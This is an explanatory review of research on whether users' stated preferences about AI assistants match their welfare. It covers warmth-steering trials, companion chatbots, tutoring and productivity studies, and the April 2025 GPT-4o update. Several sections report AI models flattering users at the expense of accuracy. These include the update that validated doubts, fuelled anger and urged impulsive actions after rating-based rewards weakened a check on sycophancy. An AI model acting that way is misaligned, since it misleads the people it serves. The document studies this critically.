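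People ranked urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06, just ahead of effort at 2.18, but effort matched their 750 choices better. Lai and colleagues used the choices to give each email a preference score, then measured how well each factor tracked those scores on a scale from −1 to 1. The result was 0.597 for effort and about zero for urgency.

They then tried to predict the choices with three sets of weights.

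| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type of request | Choices predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal for all factors | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| People's rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| People's choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that relying on what users say about themselves actively misleads designers, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. The difference between the second and third rows is only 27 choices out of 750, and the last set of weights had the advantage of coming from the same collection of choices. The average rankings of urgency and effort were almost tied, yet the second row gives urgency a third more weight than effort. A designer who had read the rankings as a tie would have made a smaller mistake.

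Urgency may also have had opposite effects on routine and new requests, which could cancel out in an average. People wanted help with urgent emails more when the request was routine than when it was new. A deadline may make people keener to hand over a routine reply and more reluctant to hand over an unusual one. The interaction was not statistically significant, but with only 16 emails to compare, the test could easily have missed it.

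People gave different reasons during the study than they did at the end. They mentioned urgency in 20% of cases and the complexity of the reply in 15% when explaining each choice as they made it. Looking back at the end, 66% of people mentioned urgency and 32% mentioned effort. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are stressful and easy to remember, and that "I had a deadline" sounds more professional than "I didn't want to think about it". A developer would probably get better answers by asking people about a particular email than by asking when they generally want help.

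The study measured hypothetical choices, since nobody had to write or send a reply. Participants could easily say which of two emails they wanted help with, but many were wrong about why. They could still be right about what is good for them. A manager may say that help matters most when she is short of time, and she may be right about her welfare even if her choices depend on effort. The study did not measure whether the help would have reduced participants' stress or saved them an evening's work.

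### Choices compared with written instructions

People can also tell an AI what they want and let it act for them. Ellis and Huang tested how well this works with gambles, where an experimenter can pay out on every decision. The 267 American adults they analysed chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. They then chose from 13 new pairs themselves. Participants could win money from their own choices or the AI's, so they had a reason to write clearly.

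Claude Opus 4.5 had to predict the second set of choices from different kinds of information.

| What the AI had to go on | New choices predicted |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The AI could predict 65% of choices knowing nothing about the person. Giving it the person's instructions added about six percentage points, and giving it their choices added about nine. Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

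The gap came largely from what people left out of their instructions. When Claude wrote instructions from someone's 13 choices, using the same information that the person had seen, those instructions predicted the person's new choices about as well as the 13 choices did. Written instructions can therefore carry nearly all the useful information. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, against 1,546 for the AI's, and used words such as "highest" and "chance" far more often, while the AI wrote about "expected" and "value". Instructions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own, although GPT-5.4 predicted 74% of choices when given Claude's instructions.

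Predictions were less accurate for people with less consistent attitudes to risk. Suppose someone prefers a certain £30 to an 80% chance of £40, but also prefers a 20% chance of £40 to a 25% chance of £30. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so under expected utility theory the preference should not flip. Many people's preferences do flip, a pattern associated with the economist Maurice Allais. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals per person. For people with none, predictions from choices were not significantly more accurate than predictions from instructions. Each extra reversal lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 points and from choices by 2.6. A plausible explanation is that people find it hard to describe a preference for certainty on top of a general view about risk, but their choices still reveal it.

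Participants also chose which of the two AIs would act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not significantly better than chance. So a developer cannot assume that users know whether to describe what they want or let the system learn from their behaviour. Models also differed in how they handled conflicts between the two kinds of information. When an AI had both and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

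The outcome measured here was again a choice, this time with real money. An AI would score 100% if it matched all of a person's choices, including those made through inattention. Someone might write "take the higher average payout" and then avoid a good gamble because it made her nervous. Her instructions would count as a poor prediction of her choice, although she might consider them the better policy. Ellis and Huang say that a person's true preference may be unclear when statements and choices differ for reasons such as impatience or wanting to look good.

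### Advice that flatters

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how it affects people who ask AI about a quarrel. They found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

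Two experiments with 1,604 people compared AI replies that took the user's side with replies that did not. In one, participants read a reply about a dispute after imagining themselves as the person online commenters had judged to be in the wrong. In the other, they chatted with a model about a real conflict from their own lives. In both, people who got the agreeable replies became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

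Cheng and colleagues measured judgments and intentions immediately afterwards, but not whether anyone apologised or how the relationships fared. Apologising is not always good for a person, and some participants in the second experiment were presumably in the right. But because participants were randomly assigned to a model, the two groups should have been in the right about equally often. The agreeable model made people more certain without giving them better grounds for certainty, and they liked it more. A developer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the model that left them less inclined to make up.

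The version of the paper that *Science* published in 2026 reports a third experiment and similar effects. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. People preferred the chatbots that agreed with them, held more extreme and more confident views after talking to them, and considered those chatbots unbiased. This last finding is a problem for any survey that asks users whether an assistant is fair. These experiments measured opinions, though, and a more extreme opinion is not in itself a loss of welfare.

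### Learning and working speed

People can also misjudge how much an AI has helped them with a task. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. During maths practice, some students used an interface much like ordinary ChatGPT, some used an AI tutor that gave hints written with teachers' help and was set up not to reveal answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. All then took an exam without AI.

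| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam. Those who had used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better than the others. Both groups had just solved more problems, and may have taken this as a sign of learning.

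The study measured exam performance soon after practice, so it supports a narrow conclusion about learning. The result matters for welfare if competence is good in itself or if the students needed the maths later. A student who only wanted to finish his homework got what he wanted from the chatbot.

Students don't always misjudge such tools. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with a carefully designed AI tutor and another in an active-learning class. The students learned more with the tutor and also felt more engaged and motivated, so a developer could have trusted their reactions. The two cases differ in how students performed on a later test without AI, which a developer could not have inferred from their enthusiasm alone.

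Experienced workers can make similar errors about their own speed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. They had taken 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

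The programmers had used the tools on dozens of tasks between them and still got the direction of the effect wrong. Their experience did not correct the mistake because each programmer did each task only once, with or without AI, and could not observe how long it would have taken the other way. Similarly, someone wondering whether a warm assistant has made her less lonely cannot observe how lonely she would have been without it.

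In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up that it had begun the previous August with newer tools. Programmers returning from the first study appeared to be 18% faster with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits appeared to be 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. The original slowdown should therefore not count as evidence about current systems, but the first study is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge a tool they have just used.

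METR considered the new estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and those may have been the tasks where AI saved the most time. The programmers may also have found the work more pleasant with AI, which would benefit them even if they worked no faster, but METR measured performance, using the time tasks took.

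## Randomized trials of chatbots lasting several weeks

Most of the experiments described so far ended within a single session. To find out how a chatbot affects people's well-being, researchers have to randomly assign people to different versions, keep them using it for weeks, and measure the same things before and after. A few teams have done this since 2025. The largest trial compared warm and cool versions of one model, and developers of general-purpose assistants face almost exactly this choice.

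### Setting a model's warmth

Kirk and colleagues wanted versions of a model that differed in warmth and in as little else as possible. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model that anyone can download and modify. They altered its activations, the long lists of numbers that represent a conversation as it passes through the model's layers, rather than giving it written instructions to be friendly, because users can override such instructions during a conversation.

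They started with about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. From these they trained a "steering vector" v, a list of numbers that the software adds to the activations h at one layer:

steered activations = h + λv

The training adjusted v until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cool reply more likely. The multiplier λ sets how strongly v is applied, and at 0 the model is ordinary Llama. The trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose roughly linearly with λ, and the replies stayed coherent. The setting was also hard to override. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner, strongly steered versions moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale of warmth, while models with written instructions moved by about 4 points.

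However, the vector also made the model more sycophantic. On standard tests, sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a somewhat wider range of λ than the trial used. Some of the effects attributed to warmth in the trial may therefore come from flattery. A developer who trains a model to be warm may well get both, so the combination is realistic, but the trial can't show what warmth would do without flattery.

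The main trial ran in spring 2025. Of 2,028 British adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation, and 91% of those reached the end. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned how warm the model was, whether the conversations covered emotional matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants rated the model after every conversation, answered questions about attachment every Friday, and completed the health questionnaires at the start and end. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one conversation, and about 87% returned for a survey about a month later. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so comparisons between the studies are weaker than comparisons within either.

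The main results compare the two warm settings with the two cool ones and leave out ordinary Llama. So they measure the difference between a warm assistant and a deliberately cold one, which is probably larger than the difference between a warm assistant and an ordinary one.

### How the appeal of warmth changed

People found the warm models more engaging, but the models' lead shrank from 11 points out of 100 in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth, averaging 7.4 over the month. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would therefore have overstated the month's average lead by 3.6 points, or about 49%, and would have expected nearly three times the lead that remained at the end.

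Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cool ones, which were formal and impersonal, rose by 0.19. First ratings therefore understate people's later liking for a cool assistant at least as much as they overstate it for a warm one. If both trends stayed linear, the gap would close after about twelve more sessions, but novelty often wears off quickly at first and then more slowly, and the trial stopped at four weeks.

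People found the warm models more engaging than the cool ones on both the first and last days, so the early ratings correctly predicted which models people would prefer, but not by how much. The size of that preference matters to a developer deciding how much else to sacrifice for warmth. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between warm and cool models, and that difference did not change significantly over the month.

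Appeal peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, where the model showed more emotion and claimed more personal experience than people seemed to want from a machine. A survey asking people to choose between "warm" and "cool" would not reveal this peak. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already on the warm side and not far from the peak.

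### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a strong urge to play a machine he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues tested whether something similar, though milder, happens with warm AI. They measured liking by daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was. They measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt each week that their conversations had finished, which they call separation distress.

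| Measure (0–100) | Warm minus cool | Over the month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm models |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm models |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | Grew among people discussing emotional topics, compared with policy |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

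Falling excitement and growing attachment are not worrying in themselves, since most good friendships change in the same way. Kirk and colleagues argue that this case is different because people also felt less understood as the weeks passed. On average, though, people still felt more understood by the warm models than by the cool ones. The sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access. Some of it may have been ordinary regret at ending something they had done every day for a month.

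To avoid relying only on questionnaires, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or leave at once. The pay was fixed, so those who stayed spent extra time for no extra money. After the month-long trial, 44% chose to say goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single conversation. Those who stayed had reported more sadness, averaging 66 out of 100, compared with 36 for those who left. But the choice to say goodbye did not differ significantly between warm and cool models, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Some of them may have stayed out of politeness or curiosity.

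The rise in demand for AI companionship matters most to anyone planning a survey, because it shows that using the product can change people's answers. In the single-conversation study, warmth made no significant difference to people's intentions a month later. This suggests repeated use is needed to raise demand, although the two groups also answered at different times. People in the longer trial answered just after their last conversation, and nobody asked them again a month later to see whether their interest had lasted.

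Use also changed what people thought the product was. After talking to warm models, participants placed the AI 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and they scored 5 points higher on a measure of belief that AI is actually conscious. Everyone had used the same underlying model, and only the steering differed. A friendlier manner is poor evidence that a model is conscious, so people's answers after a month's use shouldn't be treated as simply better informed than their answers before it.

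### One extra person in 23

Average trends can hide what happens to individuals, so Kirk and colleagues fitted two trend lines for each participant, one for liking and one for wanting. They then sorted people by the directions of the two lines.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | Rising | 45.2% |
| Falling | Falling | 18.1% |
| Rising | Falling | 13.8% |
| Falling | Rising | 23.0% |

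The researchers treat the last pattern as a possible sign of dependency, and it was more common with warm models. They expressed the difference as the "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with warm models − share affected with cool models)

The result was 23, which means a difference of 1/23, or about 4.3 percentage points. With the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people who used warm models and 21% of those who used cool ones showed the pattern. Of every 23 people who used a warm model, about five would have shown the pattern with a cool one too, and one more showed it because of the warmth.

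The estimate is imprecise. Kirk and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase in risk, and obtained a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the data are compatible with a difference of anywhere from almost zero to about 9 percentage points, or one extra person in every 11 or 12. The evidence was stronger when they compared people who discussed emotions with a warm model and people who discussed policy with a cool one. The difference was one extra person in 11, with a p-value of 0.002, but this comparison combines the effects of topic and warmth.

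The pattern is also far from a diagnosis. The researchers sorted people only by whether their liking and sadness trended up or down, so someone whose liking slipped from 90 to 88 while their sadness rose from 10 to 12 would count. Sadness at an ending is only an indirect sign of a drive to continue, and the rise in sadness in the last week would have put more people in the group. Participants also couldn't show the behaviour that makes dependency harmful, such as staying up all night with the chatbot or neglecting a job, because the researchers set the length and number of the conversations and paid people to turn up. Heavier use at home might produce more dependency than the trial found, or less if people who were tiring of the model stopped using it. The estimate comes from one model, now well behind the best available, over four weeks.

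### Mood and health

People felt slightly better after talking to a warm model than to a cool one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit faded over the month and did not carry over to the health measures. Warmth changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another, so these intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects, good or bad, over four weeks.

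The average effect could be near zero because some people benefited while others were harmed. The participants were a cross-section of adults, and a warm assistant may affect isolated people more.

People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may not have hurt them, since they were no different from people who had only one conversation, while those who discussed policy were better off than that group. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the emotional conversations took up time participants could have spent on something more beneficial. This part of the argument relies on the comparison between studies, and one of its figures looks like a misprint. The paper gives the benefit of policy conversations as 0.09 standard deviations, but the interval runs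 from 0.08 to 0.25, so the estimate is far from its centre.

In the trial, users preferred the warm models and were no worse off for having them, which could support giving people what they ask for. But they also became more attached to a product that had no detectable benefit for their health, which could concern someone who puts measured outcomes first.

### Support that people had chosen

Kirk and colleagues assigned the level of warmth, so their main comparison does not show whether people do better with a level they chose themselves. Shi and colleagues studied choice directly in the four studies of *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), but their participants chose between an AI and a person, not between warm and cool models.

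In the first study, 229 people recalled a recent emotional experience, said whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or another participant, and rated what they expected from each. About 75% chose the AI, compared with 70% in the second study and 63% in the third. Across all three, people expected more emotional support from a human and less judgement from an AI, and these two expectations were the best predictors of their choice. The human they could choose was an anonymous stranger, which probably explains much of the preference for AI.

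The second and third studies then randomly assigned people to a five-minute text conversation with an AI or a human, regardless of which they had chosen. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Among people who had chosen an AI, those who got one were 1.2 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who got a human. They also enjoyed the conversation more, felt more empathy and were keener to continue. Among people who had chosen a human, those who got the AI showed no significant advantage in enjoyment, empathy or desire to continue. They were still about half a point more satisfied, so the paper's title is slightly too strong.

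Differences in the AI's replies don't seem to explain this. Shi and colleagues had a language model score the replies for empathy and found no difference between those sent to people who had chosen AI and those sent to people who had not, so the two groups apparently experienced similar replies differently.

This is some of the best evidence for asking people first. A question that took a few seconds identified the people who would rate AI support well above a stranger's. People who choose AI may differ from the rest in many other ways, so the result does not show that choosing improved the conversation. This limitation hardly matters to a developer who only needs to know whom to offer a feature to.

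But the choices rested partly on mistaken expectations. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to a human found them 1.2 points less judgemental than expected, and people who talked to an AI found it 1.1 points more supportive than expected. Fear of judgement was one of the main reasons for choosing AI, so some people were avoiding strangers who would have judged them less than they feared. People's stated preferences predicted what they would enjoy, even though they were not well informed about the alternative.

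The conversation affected what people wanted next. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger for their next emotional experience, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The gap was significant and in the same direction both among people who had initially chosen AI and among those who had initially chosen a human.

Most of this gap came from the group that talked to a human. Before the conversation, 358 of the 529 people in the AI group (68%) had chosen AI, as had 258 of the 415 in the human group (62%). Preference for AI rose by only about two percentage points after people talked to an AI, but fell by about 17 after they talked to a human. These changes are approximate because the wording of the question changed slightly between the two measurements. Still, they suggest that five minutes with a friendly stranger moved people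 at least as much as five minutes with a chatbot did. The paper raises the concern that easy access to AI will gradually draw people away from each other, but its figures suggest that contact with people can draw them back.

### A month of ChatGPT

The fourth study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested for a lasting shift in a 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI. In the trial, 981 people talked to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to one of three types of conversation. One group received personal prompts, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for. Another received impersonal prompts, such as how historical events shaped technology, and a third could talk about anything.

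At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick both a chatbot and a human, so the figures do not add up to 100%.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
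| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The last row is a before-and-after comparison, so news coverage or a change of season could also explain the change. The differences between topics are better evidence because all three groups lived through the same month. People who kept to impersonal topics hardly changed, so it seems that discussing personal matters with the chatbot, not just getting used to it, made people want to do so again. At the end, far more people still chose a human than an AI.

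On day 1, 32% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20% of the impersonal group. With roughly 330 people in each group, chance would rarely produce such a gap. Dropout may have caused it, because the final sample included only 981 of the 2,539 people who had enrolled, and different sorts of people may have persisted with each topic. Shi and colleagues allowed for day-1 answers and still found a clear difference between topics, but a trial that loses this many people gives weaker evidence than its random assignment suggests.

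They also found that people were more likely to choose AI at the end if the chatbot had often validated their feelings or expressed affection towards them. But the researchers did not randomize how often the chatbot did this. A person who brings more troubles to a chatbot will receive more sympathy from it, and may already have been starting to prefer it.

In the original analysis of the trial, which looked at welfare, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised slightly less. A measure that merged loneliness and contact could miss this combination. However, the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season might explain both changes.

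Their first version, from March 2025, also reported very small differences between the assigned conditions. For the same amount of use, people with voice versions were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, and people assigned personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than those who could discuss anything. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reported no significant effects from the assigned conditions. The early findings about voice and topic still circulate, but they should therefore carry little weight.

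The best-known finding from the first version was that people who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier, without either causing the other. A trial would have to assign people to different amounts of use to test the effect of heavy use. Use was also light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour.

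The fourth study by Shi and colleagues and the study by Fang and colleagues use data from the same 981 people, so they are not independent trials. Together, they suggest that the assigned topic changed whom people wanted to talk to, without a detectable change in loneliness or dependence.

### Replika and word games

Unlike these two month-long trials, Guingrich and Graziano's (2025) *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* included a group randomly assigned to go without a chatbot. The researchers asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Word games are a good comparison because they also involve reading, typing and a daily routine, without providing company.

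Participants completed a loneliness questionnaire and a broader one about social health, which asked, for example, whether they felt they belonged in their community. Overall, three weeks of using Replika made no significant difference to their social health or relationships. The trial was small, so it could have missed a meaningful benefit or harm. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, roughly four times the largest social benefit within Kirk and colleagues' interval.

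The researchers also found that people with a stronger desire for company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and that those who saw it as more human reported a larger impact on their dealings with family and friends. The impact scale ran from harmful to helpful, with 4 as the neutral point. The researchers scored each answer by its distance from 4 in either direction, so answers of 1 and 7 both scored 3. A high score therefore means that a person thought the chatbot had a large effect, which could be harmful or helpful.

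Nobody assigned people to see the chatbot as human, so this is a correlation within the trial. A person with a vivid imagination might both attribute feelings to Replika and notice large effects on their life. The result still suggests that developers should ask prospective users how much they want company, as well as whether they want a warm assistant, because people who badly want company may respond differently from those who just like a friendly tone.

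### Where the trials agree and clash

Across the trials, several weeks of brief daily conversation with a chatbot produced little or no average change in health or social life. This held for three different products and different comparison groups. Where the trials tested whether use changes preferences, they found that it does. In Britain, warm models and emotional topics both increased interest in AI companionship. In the ChatGPT trial, personal topics increased willingness to confide in AI, but impersonal topics did not.

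The trials had different results on whether emotional conversation makes people depend on the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found that it increased reliance by 8.6 points out of 100, and that the gap grew over the month. The first analysis by Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence among people assigned personal topics, and the revised one found no significant effect. Different definitions of dependence may explain some of this disagreement. Kirk and colleagues counted acting on the AI's advice as reliance, and someone who asks a chatbot about a real problem is more likely to get advice they can act on than someone debating transport policy. Fang and colleagues asked whether people felt they needed the chatbot and were distressed at being apart from it, so a person could easily score high on one measure and low on the other. The comparison groups also differed, since people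 in the ChatGPT trial who could talk about anything sometimes talked about their feelings.

Psychiatric News (2025) describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that, unlike these products, was designed as a treatment. Its developers trained it on simulated therapy sessions written by a team that included a psychiatrist and a psychologist. The 210 participants had symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating, and 106 of them received access, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks. The magazine called the results promising. People with symptoms have more room to improve than a cross-section of the public, and Therabot had a specific purpose. Conversation with an AI may therefore still help some people, even though a warm general-purpose model showed no benefit.

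### A year of use

People may keep an assistant for much longer than four weeks, but the longer studies are not randomized. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who had used the app intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for companionship a year later. People who were more engaged with it at the second survey also spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being.

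Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displace human company. Their results fit that account, but they fit the reverse equally well, because the measures of current use, time with other people and well-being all came from the second survey. Someone who moved to a new city and lost touch with friends would have less company, feel worse and perhaps talk to a chatbot more. If use at the start had done lasting harm, we might expect it to predict well-being a year later even after the researchers allowed for earlier well-being and current use, but it did not. The indirect associations through continued use were also very small, at about −0.02 to −0.03 on a standardised scale. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey.

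No trial has asked people which version of an assistant they want, randomly assigned them to one and followed them for a year. Kirk and colleagues came closest. Before the trial, they asked participants how warm, personal and human-like their ideal AI would be, and sorted everyone in their two main studies into "enthusiasts" (56%) and "sceptics" (44%). Their main results held when they allowed for this difference. But the questions were about AI in general, not the versions on offer, and the trial lasted a month.

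The missing trial would ask people whether they want a warm or a cool assistant, then randomly assign them one or the other. If people did better with the version they had asked for, their answers would contain information about their welfare. If everyone did better with the same version, the developer could learn more from measuring outcomes than from asking. Repeating the question every few months would show how much each version had changed what its users wanted.

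## What products already in use have shown

After releasing a product, developers learn things they could not have learned from a survey or four-week trial. They have ratings from millions of conversations, records of who comes back, and complaints from unhappy users. But they rarely have a comparison group, and most of this information is about what people like. Social media has been around longer, and economists have compared what its users choose with how they fare.

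### An update that users liked

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On the night of 27 April, after two days of monitoring, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

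OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

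Most of the evidence before the launch was favourable. The model did well on OpenAI's fixed datasets, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy, partly because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it, so the company had to weigh users' approval against a few testers' vague unease. It gave more weight to users' approval, and later said this was the wrong decision.

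The users in the A/B test were reacting to individual replies. Nobody asked them whether they wanted an assistant that agreed with them about everything, and most would presumably have said no. Asking that general question in advance might have served OpenAI better than the ratings did. The written rule against sycophancy would also have been enough if anyone had tested the model against it.

It is harder to say how much weight the expert testers' unease deserved. A company would release very little if it held back every release that bothered someone. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI has not said how often testers feel that a model is slightly off and turn out to be wrong.

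The episode is also weaker evidence about welfare than its fame suggests, because OpenAI published neither the A/B results nor any measure of how users fared during those few days. The launch also exposed far more people to the update than a test would. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose that one user in 10,000 has a conversation that goes badly wrong each week. An A/B test with 50,000 users would include about five such conversations a week, and the thousands of users who enjoyed a compliment would outweigh them in the results. Among 500 million users there would be 50,000 a week, and some of those users would share theirs publicly.

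OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It said it would block launches over problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It began adding tests for sycophancy, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers, but they may well be the product's keenest users.

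OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. No survey before GPT-4o's original release could have accounted for this, because respondents would have been thinking about a product that people mainly used for other things.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, some comparing the loss to losing a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again. The figure probably understates the model's following, because people on the free plan couldn't choose it. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is hundreds of thousands of people.

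The protests are strong evidence that some people wanted GPT-4o, but ambiguous evidence that it was good for them, because people may also protest at losing something merely habit-forming. Attachment can also form quickly. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) found that over five weeks, attachment rose sharply among people who were encouraged to talk to an ordinary assistant about personal matters every day, and who had not picked that assistant for how well it suited them.

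Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that some users had asked for the flattering style back because nobody in their lives had ever encouraged them. On a hedonist view, the encouragement may have done these users good, particularly if they had nowhere else to get it. On an objective list theory, it matters whether the praise was deserved and whether it helped them to do anything. On a desire theory, the benefit depends on whether they wanted encouragement from any source or only from someone who meant it.

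Researchers can learn from a model's withdrawal because every user loses it on the same date, whether or not they are ready to stop. If former users were still doing worse three months later than similar people who had never used the model, that would suggest it had been helping them. If they were upset for two weeks and then fine, their protests would reflect the pain of stopping more than the value of the product. Complaints posted on the day of the withdrawal can't show which of these is true, because users might complain in either case.

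### Favourable ratings for risky conversations

The GPT-4o update was a single faulty release. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in everyday use of Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. This definition leaves out pleasure. It is closest to an objective list theory that includes knowledge and autonomy, or to a desire theory that counts only a person's deeper commitments. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS is no less empowered.

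It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what somebody values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They took 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three risks. Anthropic gives the rate for severe reality distortion as a fraction, and BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* does the same for action distortion.

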